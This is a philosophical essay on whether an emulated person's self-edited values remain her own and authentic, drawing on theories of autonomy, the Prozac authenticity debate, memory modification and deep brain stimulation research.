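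Philosophers discuss this kind of complaint as a question of autonomy, or self-government, and they disagree about what makes a value a person's own. On structural theories, the answer depends only on how her present desires fit together, while on historical theories it also depends on how she came to have them.

### Desires about desires

The best-known structural theory comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires, which he called higher-order. Someone may want a cigarette and also want that craving to stop moving her to smoke. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her to act. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, illustrates this with Frankfurt's two drug addicts, who will both take the drug whatever they think about it. The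 willing addict approves of his craving and so makes it his own, while the unwilling addict experiences hers as an alien force.

Other philosophers replace higher-order desires with a person's judgements about what is worth doing, her long-term plans, or what she cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) classes all of these as coherentist theories. On the strict versions, neither the origin nor the content of the higher-order attitudes affects whether she is autonomous.

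A structural theorist will say that Ana's calmness with frightened patients after her edit is her own if she is glad to be calm, but not if she wishes that their fear still moved her. An emulation could meet this condition too easily. After turning down her distress, Ana could delete her wish to feel more, and any regret about deleting it. Her attitudes would then be consistent because she had edited them to be.

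The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports a similar objection about ordinary people, that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's higher-order judgements as much as her other desires. If she checks those judgements against still higher ones, she starts a regress. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment to a desire settles the matter at every level, but Ana could install that decisiveness too.

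### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele gave the standard case against structural theories in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In it, Ann is a philosopher who built her own devotion to her work and enjoys almost every minute of her very long days. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided after careful thought that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to produce more. He hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and brainwashers who secretly give Beth the same ranking of values and erase the values that would compete with it. Beth is now devoted to philosophy, and when she reflects on her devotion, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers.

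A structural theorist has to treat the two women alike, although most people feel that Beth's devotion is not really hers. Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that the brainwashers can leave Beth's ability to question her values intact, so damage of that kind may not explain the difference. They can make the new values so central that Beth judges the rest of her life by them and seldom thinks to question them.

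Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a historical test. A desire is a person's own if she attended to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman says he hopes the test will also apply to values and character traits. The test does not require people to have created their own values, and Christman accepts that nobody is self-made. A woman who picked up a love of folk songs from her parents passes if she would not have minded how it happened.

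Beth seems to fail the test, because her old self, who cared about other things, would have fought the brainwashers. But if someone shows the new Beth a film of what they did, she may be grateful to them. Christman later revised the test to ask whether a person would feel alienated from a value after sustained reflection on its history. Weimer objects that a person's present mind determines the answer, and the brainwashers designed Beth's. Asking only the old Beth would avoid this problem, but that standard would also let the bigot's old self disown the loss of his prejudice in a new town. Christman's original wording also allows the judge to be the person partway through the change, who can still resist it.

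### The structuralists' reply

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, his responsibility for acting on it does not depend on how he came to have it. On this view, which Frankfurt's critics find incredible, Beth is as responsible as Ann for what she does out of devotion to her work.

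Talbert defends a similar conclusion without relying on levels of desire. He discusses another of Mele's characters, a woman whom manipulators secretly turn into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, she shows ill will towards her victim, who can reasonably resent her without knowing how she came to care so little about his safety.

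This argument is fairly persuasive about how other people may respond to Ana, but it doesn't address her own complaint. If the hospital made her indifferent to a frightened patient, the patient might reasonably resent her, and she might also have grounds to resent the hospital.

Structuralists can add that everyone's first values come from somebody else, so Beth is in the same position as any child. In a 2025 paper, Mele considers Mickey, a very nice little boy who is just becoming responsible for what he does. Suppose manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks a child's first values are a matter of dumb luck, so it cannot matter how he got them. Mele replies that blaming Mickey would still seem unfair, because he had begun to learn from the consequences of his actions and would probably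 not have been unkind without the manipulation. A person can therefore have grounds to object when someone replaces her values, even if she did little to choose the old ones.

Historical theories have their own difficulty with emulations. Mele imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that grow up unconscious and then receive a copy of someone's complete psychological profile, including apparent memories of things the body never did. They live for no more than a minute. Like a minuteling, a newly started emulation has a copied past. If people could own their values only after they had acted, Ana would have owned none of hers on her first morning as an emulation, unless she really was the woman she remembered being.

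Mele takes no position on whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides, so he does not require a responsible person to have any particular history. He rules out only one sort, in which the person was responsible for her long-standing values and they left no room for acting in a certain way. Manipulators then suddenly transformed those values without her consent, and afterward she could avoid acting that way only by drawing on the implanted values, if she could avoid it at all. A new emulation need not have such a history, but Ana would if the hospital replaced her conscience overnight.

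### When nobody else does the editing

Mele's condition does not apply to Ana's own edits, because she consents to them. He made a similar exception in his 1995 theory, on which a value is not a person's own if it bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and she therefore cannot shed it. As Weimer notes, this does not apply if she arranged the bypassing herself.

Whether that exception is right depends partly on what was wrong in Beth's case. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare two explanations. On manipulator-focused views, the problem is that another agent imposed his will on the victim, while on bypassing views, it is that her new attitudes bypassed her capacity to assess them. They start with two more of Mele's characters. Chuck is a killer who long ago made himself wholeheartedly cruel. Sally was one of the kindest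 people on Earth until psychologists implanted Chuck's values in her as she slept, and the next afternoon she killed a neighbour. De Marco and Cyr add Natalie, who was as kind as Sally had been until a strange natural force transformed her.

If Natalie seems no more responsible than Sally, a manipulator cannot be essential to the explanation. The philosopher Xiaofei Liu has argued that cases with a natural cause favour manipulator-focused views, but De Marco concludes in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that they give defenders of bypassing views no reason to switch. An emulation could end up like Natalie because of a damaged file. Ana would take little comfort in knowing that nobody had intended her new values, so the absence of an outside manipulator cannot be enough to make a self-edit sound.

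Some bypassing is harmless. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes messages at him that produce an urge he can resist about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether such urges come from the messages or arise in the normal way. Similarly, an edit that gave Ana a slight twinge when she saw a caged hen would leave her free to decide what to make of it.

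With larger edits, much depends on the quality of her consent. She might agree to lower her distress at the end of a double shift, when she would welcome almost anything that promised sleep. Christman's condition about factors that inhibit self-reflection would discount that agreement. She might also agree because the hospital promotes calm doctors. This is harder to classify, since people can think clearly under pressure and still give in to it. Or she might agree three days after another edit had made her more impulsive. Her consent would then be no better than the edit that helped produce it, so anyone asking whether her calmness was her own would have to examine the earlier edit too.

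The later Ana never had a chance to refuse. If she is the same person as the earlier Ana, it may seem that she did consent, just as someone who signed a contract on Monday is still the person who signed it on Friday. But if a great enough change makes it natural to speak of a new self, as Parfit thought, a drastic self-edit begins to resemble what the dean did to Beth, even though Ana did it to herself. A small edit would be more like an ordinary change of mind.

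Consent at the start also doesn't guarantee control later. Mele's example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict to experience certain effects directly. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and wants to end it, but the craving is too strong. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer adds a second addict, who has the willpower and treatment she would need to quit, but the drug keeps her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should, so she is as stuck as Alice. Ana would be more likely to end up like Weimer's addict than like Alice, since an edit to a value often removes the wish to undo it.

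Being unable to change a value is not always a bad sign. Martin Luther is supposed to have said of his protest against the Church that he could do no other, and few people conclude that his convictions were not his own. Weimer imagines that before Luther defended his views, he received reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages behind them. If Luther had been unable to take this in, we might doubt that he controlled his convictions. For Weimer, a person keeps control of a value only if she can recognise important new information that bears on it, reconsider the value rationally and act on her conclusion.

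The philosopher Richard Arneson suggested that a person could set her own trigger for such a review. Alice might decide to reconsider only if her husband asks her to, because she doesn't trust her own judgement while taking heroin. Weimer points out that she would need to revise this arrangement if her husband became an addict too. An emulation could easily run into the same problem. If Ana relied on a colleague to warn her that she was becoming cold, he might never do so once he had lowered his own distress.

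### Slowing, stopping or redirecting a change

Writing in 2023 about how AI systems may influence what people value, Nora Ammann proposed an account that centres on this kind of control. She asks whether a change in values is legitimate, rather than whether the new values are better than the old ones, because the change also changes the standard of judgement. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures. In Ammann's account, legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the change themselves, and how well they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening.

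She compares three people who come to love jazz. One of them, Daniel, falls asleep at a concert but has an inkling that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves jazz as much as the friend who took him. He is much like Callard's student of music appreciation, and he could have given up at any point.

Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love the music. She may have gone to the first few meetings freely, but these methods then badly weaken her ability to control what happens to her.

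Finley has no particular opinion about jazz. A video site's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, keeps offering Finley videos about jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley wasn't following up an earlier inkling of interest, the company designed the software mainly to make money, and such sites can encourage compulsive viewing. But this interferes with Finley's control much less than the cult does with Elsa's. Ammann thinks the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

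All three end up loving jazz, so people who disagree about its value can still agree about the cases. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education. These look like hard cases, because small children have little power to redirect what their parents teach them, and few people think all upbringing is illegitimate.

One reader pointed out that powerful people have already shaped many values for their own ends. Leaders stir up nationalism, for example, and employers encourage people to prize professional success. Ammann agreed and added that people can never fully escape the influence of their surroundings but can look for processes that occasionally counter it. Ana's wish to be calmer may itself have come from years in a hospital that admired calm doctors. If so, she could control every step of the edit and still be doing what someone else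 wanted.

On Ammann's account, the main fault of an instant edit is that it leaves no point at which to correct course. Ana can decide whether to begin, and afterwards she can decide whether to go back. But she is never partly changed, with most of her old concerns still in place to tell her that something is wrong. If she spreads the edit over fifty evenings, she can stop after any of them. Suppose that on each evening she has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing that she is losing more than she intended. Then

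chance of noticing within n evenings = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Her total chance of noticing is about 40 per cent after ten evenings and 92 per cent after fifty. But the edit may weaken the concern that would alert her. If her chance of noticing falls by a tenth after every evening, from 5 per cent to 4.5 and so on, her total chance is about 28 per cent after ten evenings and only about 40 per cent after fifty. She should therefore check herself most carefully near the beginning, and later rely more on colleagues who have not made the edit.

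A slow change can still be bad. Finley's obsession took weeks to develop, and a cult may work on its members for years. Opportunities to stop are little help to someone who, like Weimer's second addict, can no longer think clearly about using them.

With an instant edit, Ana could recover some of this control by setting her distress to return automatically to its old strength after a week. If the reversal left her memories intact, she could then look back on how she had treated her patients, with her old concern for them restored, and decide whether to make the change again. Her calmer self might cancel the reversal, so she would have to make that impossible beforehand.

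Another reader objected that a change may be acceptable even if nobody can steer it, and compared such a change to a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on. If someone approves of the change now, and a wiser future version of her would too, it seems wrong to rule it out just because she can't pause in the middle. Some edits might be dangerous to stop partway. If Yudkowsky is right that the parts of a brain depend on a delicate balance, a half-finished edit might leave Ana worse off than either the old settings or the new ones.

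Ammann took this objection seriously, but replied that there may be no single wiser self, and that in practice a person does not know what such a self would accept. She also conceded that her standard would rule out some good changes. It would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because the people affected would have no control over the change. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

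This reply is more convincing about the button than about the bridge. Whoever presses the button changes billions of people who never agreed to it, while the person on the bridge decides only for herself. If Ana has rested, asked an edited copy how it treats its patients and arranged a way back, her decision to cross is self-determined in an important sense, even though she briefly gives up control. Under a reasonable version of Ammann's view, she could cross, but she would need to prepare more for an edit she could not interrupt.

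### A descent under full control

A purely procedural test cannot rule out cases like Chuck's. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly. He freely set out to get rid of his reservations about the torture and about bullying vulnerable people, and he succeeded. Years later he stalked and killed a homeless man. Mele stipulates that Chuck was responsible for making himself cruel, and we can add that he could have stopped at any stage. His cruelty is then his own on structural theories, because he fully endorses it, and on historical theories, because he produced it himself. The change also seems legitimate by Ammann's standard.

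This is the right answer to the question of whose values they are. People blame Chuck more than Sally because his cruelty is his own, but nobody would call what happened to him moral growth.

An indefensible process can also have a good result. Mele describes a little rascal named Mike, whose values are replaced with kind ones by manipulators while he sleeps. The next day Mike is nice to a playmate, who is better off for it, but Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike morally responsible for being nice.

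Philosophers could exclude Chuck by adding a condition about what a person values. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes an approach on which people are autonomous only if they can revise their values to meet objective standards. Morally flawed values may then be a sign that someone lacks autonomy. But anyone who takes this approach must say which values are reasonable, which a procedural test was supposed to make unnecessary. The approach may also give Chuck an undeserved excuse, since the worse he made himself, the easier it would be to say that his values were not his own.

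Suppose Ana follows a gentler version of Chuck's path. Each month for five years, she reads the best arguments against reducing her compassion, then reduces it slightly. She pauses whenever a colleague objects and keeps a backup from before every step. She remains able to stop and thinks seriously about it each time, but always decides to continue. By the end, she might see a frightened patient as little more than a delay in her schedule. Her colleagues could find no fault with how she controlled the process. If they thought she was now a worse person, they would have to explain what was wrong with the person she had become.

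## Is a person with edited values still authentic?

Ana's colleagues might start by saying that she is not herself any more, as people say about friends who join a sect or come home from a war. This is a complaint about authenticity, or being true to oneself. Ana can't answer it by pointing out that she controlled every step, because they are objecting to how badly the new Ana fits the old one. But she may tell them that she feels more like herself than ever.

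### Tess and Prozac

The psychiatrist Peter Kramer heard similar claims from patients who took Prozac, an antidepressant introduced in the late 1980s. His book *Listening to Prozac* (1993) began the modern debate about drugs and authenticity. His main example is Tess, the eldest of ten children, who survived an abusive childhood, brought up her siblings and became a successful executive. When she became depressed, Kramer gave her an older drug, imipramine. Her symptoms lifted and she told him, "I am myself again", though she was still subdued and easily hurt.

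Prozac did much more. Within weeks Tess was going on three dates a weekend and had stopped thinking about the married man who had rejected her. She became firmer with the union leaders she negotiated with at work. She also stopped feeling a heightened responsibility for people in trouble, and moved farther from her depressed mother than she had ever lived. She called this a "loss of seriousness" and was relieved by it. Kramer wondered whether the pill had taken away her warm-heartedness, but she kept up her voluntary work in the housing projects where she had grown up.

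Tess stopped taking Prozac after about nine months. Eight months later she asked to go back on it because "I am not myself." Kramer wondered who she had been for the previous twenty or thirty years. He also noted that she may have been feeling the same as she had on imipramine, when she had said she was herself again. If so, the same state felt like her true self compared with depression and like an illness compared with Prozac. In a later book, excerpted on BookBrowse, Kramer recalls other patients who said they were themselves "at last", although they had been cautious and pessimistic even before they first became depressed.

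Tess's request is better evidence than Ana's contentment in one respect, because Tess had been off Prozac for months when she asked for more, while Ana's edit is still acting on her when she approves of it. But Tess's time on the drug had given her a new standard for how she ought to feel, and Kramer thought she might be sliding back into depression.

Cases as dramatic as Tess's may be rare. Erler (2013), in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change*, points out that Kramer's evidence is anecdotal and that systematic studies of antidepressants in healthy people have found nothing comparable. However, a 1998 study found that Paxil, a similar drug, made healthy volunteers somewhat less hostile and more sociable. Tess may have been depressed since childhood, and Prozac may simply have removed the illness.

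### Elliott's accountant

Kramer coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for giving drugs such as Prozac to people who are not ill. The bioethicist Carl Elliott wrote that he would be worried if Prozac gave him a better personality, "simply because it isn't my personality". In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, raised a similar fear in *Beyond Therapy*, that people who used technology to improve themselves risked "turning into someone else".

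Taken literally, this would mean that the original person no longer existed, but Tess plainly survived her treatment. The worry is that she lost some of what made her who she was.

Elliott's best-known example is about losing touch with one's life rather than one's personality. An accountant in suburban Chicago looks at his house and his lawn mower and asks himself whether this is all there is. His psychiatrist prescribes Prozac, and he is soon at peace with his life. Elliott finds this troubling, which is easy to understand if the accountant would have found some other life more fulfilling, because his unhappiness might have led him to look for one.

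Ana's distress could be useful in the same way. Suppose it comes mostly from working on a ward with too few nurses. If she reduces the distress, she will sleep better, but the ward will still have too few nurses. If instead the ward is well run and she lies awake over deaths nobody could have prevented, her distress gives her no such useful information.

Elliott also suggests that alienation is a reasonable response to modern life in general, because people can no longer believe in anything that would guide how they live. Erler finds this less plausible. Elliott's suggestion would count against treating almost anyone's unhappiness, including that of people who have no better life to look for.

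### Finding a self and making one

People who worry about Prozac often assume the self is something a person discovers. The philosopher Charles Taylor traced this idea to the Romantics, who thought each person had her own way of being human and could lose touch with it by conforming. On this view, an edit can make someone false to herself even if she likes the result.

The alternative is that people create themselves. David DeGrazia defends this view in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), arguing that a person can be true to herself while transforming herself, because the self is not merely something she discovers. In later work he set two conditions. The project must be autonomous, meaning roughly that the person identifies with the desires behind it and would not, on careful reflection, feel alienated from their origins. It must also be honest. His example of dishonesty is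 a schoolboy from the East Coast who puts on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana. If Ana wants to be calmer, has thought about why, and tells her colleagues what she has done, her edit can be authentic self-creation.

Erler thinks these conditions leave something out. He imagines a young composer with bold ideas and an influential, narrow-minded teacher. The composer thinks the teacher's style is backward, but he removes everything original from his work to win the teacher's support. He fully endorses this decision and never lies about his opinions. Many people would still call him a sell-out. To explain why, Erler argues that some traits help define a person whether or not she identifies with them. These traits need not be inborn or permanent, and she may have worked for years to acquire them.

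In *Authenticity and Ambivalence*, the bioethicist Erik Parens (2005) argues that critics and enthusiasts share the ideal of authenticity and differ mainly in how they prefer to understand it. He associates the critics with gratitude for what people have been given, and the enthusiasts with creativity in reshaping it, but he thinks each side relies on both. For example, an enthusiast who says that Prozac released the real Tess is talking about a self that was already there, while a critic who would rather she had spent those years in psychotherapy is recommending another way for her to remake herself.

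In an essay for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, Parens suggests that people should question each other about the reasons for and against a change, then defer to a competent person's informed decision. One colleague might ask Ana whether her distress was a sign of a real problem, and another might ask what she could do for her patients if she were calmer. This seems a good way to decide whether to let Ana edit herself, but it doesn't settle whether she would be right to do so.

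Neil Levy goes further and argues that an intervention can help someone be true to herself even if the self is something we find. He compares it to a transgender woman seeking surgery because she feels it would bring her body into line with who she already is. Similarly, someone might take a drug because her timidity had always felt like an obstacle to the life she was meant for.

Levy's argument is strongest when the person felt the mismatch before the intervention. Tess seems not to have felt it, since she called her subdued state "myself" before she tried Prozac. If Ana has always felt that her distress was foreign to her, she has some reason to think an edit would free her. If she starts to feel this way only after the edit, the edit may have caused the feeling.

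Levy also tries to reconcile the two ideas of the self. He says that people's dispositions and talents suit them to some lives better than others, but that they can still change profoundly, although change is difficult and "always only partial". This describes human beings well, but an emulation might be able to change easily and completely. It would then have far fewer fixed traits to discover, and would meet much less resistance if it tried to become someone else.

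### Editing memories

A person can also change what she cares about by changing how she remembers. *Memory-Modulation* retells Erler's example of two friends, Elisabeth and Sonya, whose classmates bullied them at school. Years later the classmates invite them to parties. Sonya goes along happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. She wishes she were more like Sonya, so she takes propranolol, a drug that in this story dulls the emotional force of her memories. She still remembers what happened, but without pain or resentment, and she treats her old classmates as if she had forgiven them, although they have never apologised.

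Elisabeth has no false beliefs about her past, and she chose the drug herself. Erler argues in *Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?* (2011) that altering memories can make a life inauthentic either by making it less truthful or by preventing responses that the person has reason to have. Elisabeth had reason to resent the bullies, and the drug stopped her from resenting them.

But Sonya has the same reason and feels no resentment either, and few people would call her inauthentic. The difference must be partly due to Elisabeth's character. She takes this kind of wrong seriously, and the drug suppresses that side of her. If she had always regarded her resentment as petty, the case for calling her inauthentic would be weaker. An emulation that wanted to be more forgiving would therefore need to know what its anger was about and how much of its character the anger expressed.

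The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger thinks the answer depends on the details of the edit. In *Memory Modification and Authenticity* (2022), she distinguishes between gradual and instantaneous changes, and between altering a victim's memory and altering a perpetrator's. She is most concerned about edits that erase or rewrite facts, especially facts that explain how someone became who she is. Suppose Ana became a doctor because her brother died after a careless diagnosis. She could soften the grief and still know why she checks every result twice. But if she deleted the memory, she would keep checking without knowing why, and might eventually mistake the habit for a quirk and remove it too.

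### Coherence with other values

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) try to combine finding and making more systematically in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. They say a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she holds that fit together. They treat a value as close to a belief that something is good, so a person should be able to give reasons for it. Her values can change authentically, they argue, but only if she can make sense of the change in light of something she already valued.

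Pugh and colleagues use the example of Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who becomes generous overnight after ghosts visit him. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which persuades him to change only because he already thinks such a death would be bad. Pugh and colleagues compare him to sailors rebuilding their raft at sea, who can replace any plank but need other planks to stand on while they do it.

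Pugh and colleagues distinguish between traits and values. A 70-year-old man had electrodes implanted in his brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and the stimulation gave him sexual urges he could not control. The urges dismayed him afterwards. They were inauthentic, but his values were intact, so he could still judge whether the treatment was worth having. Apathy, another possible side effect, is more serious. An apathetic patient may want to continue the treatment because he no longer cares what it is doing to him. Pugh and colleagues would give his preference less weight, especially if he prefers something else when the stimulation is off.

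Ana could use this distinction. If she turns down her distress and finds that she has become clumsy with frightened patients, she can still dislike the clumsiness and reverse the edit. But if the edit has stopped her caring whether they are frightened, her wish to keep it deserves less weight. She could switch the edit off for a day and ask herself again, but that would return the decision to her earlier self, which has the drawbacks of prior endorsement.

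Pugh and colleagues expect some patients to feel alienated by drugs or brain stimulation, because nothing in the patients' own thinking explains the change. Talk therapy is less likely to have this effect. But Pugh and colleagues allow that consenting to drugs or stimulation can help a patient make sense of the change. For example, a woman with anorexia who chooses brain stimulation in order to stop wanting to be thin can understand her new attitude as something she was trying to achieve, even if she doesn't know how the electrodes work.

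This concession is reasonable for a patient who has one operation but risky for an emulation that edits itself every evening. Suppose Ana begins with three main values (compassion, honesty and skill) and replaces one each evening.

| Evening | What she replaces | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compassion, with calm | She values skill, and calm doctors make fewer mistakes |
| 2 | Honesty, with tact | She values calm, and blunt truths upset the ward |
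| 3 | Skill, with comfort | She values calm, and trying to improve is stressful |

By the fourth morning, none of Ana's original values is left, although each edit made sense in light of a value she kept that evening. Pugh and colleagues accept that people may eventually replace all their values in this way. Requiring one value to last through the whole series would rule out Ana, but also anyone who had slowly and thoughtfully outgrown everything they believed at fifteen.

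They could reply that some of Ana's reasons are poor. Calm doctors may make fewer mistakes, but that hardly justifies giving up compassion, and a colleague could tell her so. On the first evening she would still have enough compassion to see the colleague's point, but by the third she would have less, which would make the point harder to see.

Ana could also make her values coherent by deleting any that conflict with the rest, just as she could satisfy a structural theory by deleting her regrets. If she wants both to go home at five and to stay with a frightened patient, she could delete the second desire instead of deciding which matters more. But because Pugh and colleagues consider how a set of values developed, they can say that she removed a reason to stay without addressing it.

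Laura Waddell Ekstrom, whose theory of autonomy Pugh and colleagues draw on, says that coherent attitudes tend to last because reasons support them. Ana's new values have not lasted long, which seems a reason to suspect them. But an emulation running a thousand times as fast as a human brain could live with its new values for a year of its own time in under nine hours, so they would be old to it before anyone outside had time to question them.

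Sometimes one person has two coherent sets of values. Pugh and colleagues discuss patients with anorexia who feel they have two equally real selves. Such a patient cannot easily choose between them by asking what she values, because the answer depends on which self is answering. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill suggest that when we are uncertain, we should favour the self whose values other people would recognise as reasonable. Pugh and colleagues object that it is odd to find out who someone really is by consulting everybody else, and they fear that doctors would use this rule to override patients while claiming to serve their true selves. In Ana's hospital, where everyone admires calm doctors, her calm self would probably count as the real one under this rule.

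### After many edits

Someone who believes in a found self could say that Ana's true self stays the same however often she edits her opinion of it. Even if that is true, she would have trouble finding it. People look for their true selves in what moves them, what they do without thinking, what they remember with pride and what makes them feel alienated. Ana could edit all of these. After a hundred edits, she might look inward and find a calm, contented doctor, but she would mostly be seeing the results of her own edits.

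A person with edited values could consult a backup to see exactly how she differed from her original self, but it would not tell her which differences mattered. A backup of Tess from before she took Prozac would record a timid woman, and we would still have to decide whether the timidity was part of her or a symptom that hid what she was really like. *Erasing traumatic memories* also raises doubt about whether people have a stable core at all, since research in cognitive science has undermined some everyday ideas about the self.

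The idea that people make themselves has a different weakness. Self-creation takes time, and somebody has to care about the project until it is finished. Suppose Ana plans ten edits that will make her a calm and devoted doctor. The third makes her so calm that she loses interest in devotion, so she drops the other seven and plans ten more that will make her a good chess player. The fourth of those makes her impatient with chess. She chose every edit, but she abandoned both projects, and the woman who wanted to be a devoted doctor did not make the person who exists now.

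Ana could prevent this by protecting her commitment to the plan until she has finished, but then she could not respond if she learned halfway through that the plan was a mistake. It might be better to protect only her interest in reviewing the plan, and to leave herself free to abandon it for a reason she could explain to her earlier self.

Jean-Paul Sartre, whose existentialism influenced much of the talk of self-creation, thought that people deceive themselves when they treat their characters as fixed. In one of his examples, a man says he is an alcoholic the way a tree is a tree, as if he could do nothing about it. Sartre called this bad faith. An emulation could make such a statement true by editing itself so that it could never choose differently. It would then no longer deceive itself by saying it had no choice, but it would have used its freedom to end its self-creation.

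### Authentic but corrupt

Even if we knew whether Ana was being true to herself, we would not know whether she had become better. Experiments suggest that people tend to assume the true self is good, but Pugh and colleagues see no reason why it must be. Their account of Scrooge also applies to the story in reverse, in which a generous man has always been afraid of poverty. Three ghosts show him other generous men who died in the workhouse. He becomes a miser, and since he can explain the change by a fear he had all along, it is as authentic as Scrooge's.

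Mele's killer Chuck could likewise say that he became more fully himself when he got rid of his reservations about cruelty. But an inauthentic change may be an improvement, as it was for Mike, the little rascal whom manipulators made kind overnight. If the ghosts had simply rewired Scrooge's brain while he slept, he would still have sent his underpaid clerk a turkey for Christmas.

Erler avoids some of these results by defining authenticity partly as valuable self-expression and partly as preserving the valuable aspects of one's true self. Chuck's cruelty then doesn't count toward his authenticity. But people can apply these definitions only if they agree about what is valuable. Erler imagines a gay man from a religious community that condemns homosexuality, who takes a treatment that makes him heterosexual and is greatly relieved. (Erler stresses that no such treatment exists and that attempts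 at one tend to cause harm.) Liberals will say that the man betrayed his true self, while religious conservatives will say that he would have betrayed it by living as a gay man. They disagree about authenticity because they already disagree about homosexuality. As with theories of autonomy that require reasonable values, people can use Erler's definitions to identify moral growth only if they already know which values are good.

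Authenticity may matter even if it is a poor test of moral growth. Leuenberger (2026) argues that acting authentically makes an action more fully a person's own, and that the more a meaningful action is their own, the more meaning it adds to their life. She thinks this defends the value of authenticity against the objection that people can be authentically immoral or self-centred. Authenticity can be thought of as a multiplier, in that it adds nothing to an action that has no worth.

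On this view, it makes a difference to Ana whether she came to care about animals through her own reflection or because the hospital edited her overnight. The hens she rescues are equally well off either way, but rescuing them adds more meaning to her life if the concern is her own.

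## What do studies of changed brains and changed attitudes show?

Surgeons have been putting electrodes into people's brains for decades, and psychologists have tricked people into defending opinions they never held. Neither amounts to editing a value, and nobody can yet install one, such as a concern for hens. But this research bears on several things the arguments so far have had to assume, such as how readily people approve of a change regardless of what it was, whether they notice that they have changed, and what friends mean when they say someone is not himself or herself.

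### Patients with electrodes

Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is the closest thing people have to Ana's settings, since doctors can adjust it or switch it off. For "Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease: A Distressed Mind in a Repaired Body?" (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 patients before the operation and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better and scored higher on quality-of-life measures, yet 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves, and one felt like a machine. Of 24 couples, 17 ran into marital conflict, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working went back to their jobs.

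Philosophers have often cited these interviews as evidence that stimulation changes who people are. But the patients had also recovered suddenly from a disabling illness that they and their families had arranged their lives around. A man whose wife has dressed him for five years might feel strange to himself and quarrel with her after any treatment that let him dress himself.

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 patients and found that feeling changed could be welcome or unwelcome. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* explains their distinction. In "deteriorative estrangement", a patient feels that his self has got worse and that he can't stop it. In "restorative estrangement", he feels that the treatment has brought back parts of himself that the disease took away. Which he felt seemed to depend partly on how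 he saw himself in relation to his illness before the operation. The same shift in mood could therefore feel like a loss to some patients and a recovery to others, and asking whether they liked it would reveal little about why it mattered to them.

Other researchers have mostly met the second kind of patient. In *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, patients tended to say they had become more themselves, since they could again identify with who they were before the disease. One cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* followed six patients and five caregivers from before surgery until nine months after stimulation began. The patients who benefited felt reconnected with their earlier selves but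 still far from their ideal selves.

All these patients compared their present state with a memory. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises a 2020 study by Thomson in which the 11 patients had received their diagnoses 3 to 12 years earlier. Some of the patients and caregivers thought that stimulation had restored the self from before the illness, but nobody could observe that earlier self to check. Personality changes were most pronounced in patients whose disease was progressing, so some of what families noticed may have come from the disease rather than the electrodes.

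Measurements before and after surgery give a less dramatic picture. *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on 49 people with Parkinson's disease and their care partners, who rated the characteristics that each patient most feared losing. This is close to the list Ana could write, before an edit, of what she expects to keep. Both patients and partners rated these characteristics higher after the operation, which is reassuring about the typical patient. However, an average can hide a few people who lost what they valued, and a patient whose tremor has eased may see himself more kindly in every respect.

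The evidence that stimulation changes personality is also thin. For *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found that philosophers and ethicists were writing more and more about such changes, but very few researchers had gathered first-hand evidence of them. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (2021), Wilt, Merner and colleagues call the lack of randomised trials a general weakness of the research. Researchers also have no generally accepted definition of personality, according to the review *Deep Brain Stimulation*.

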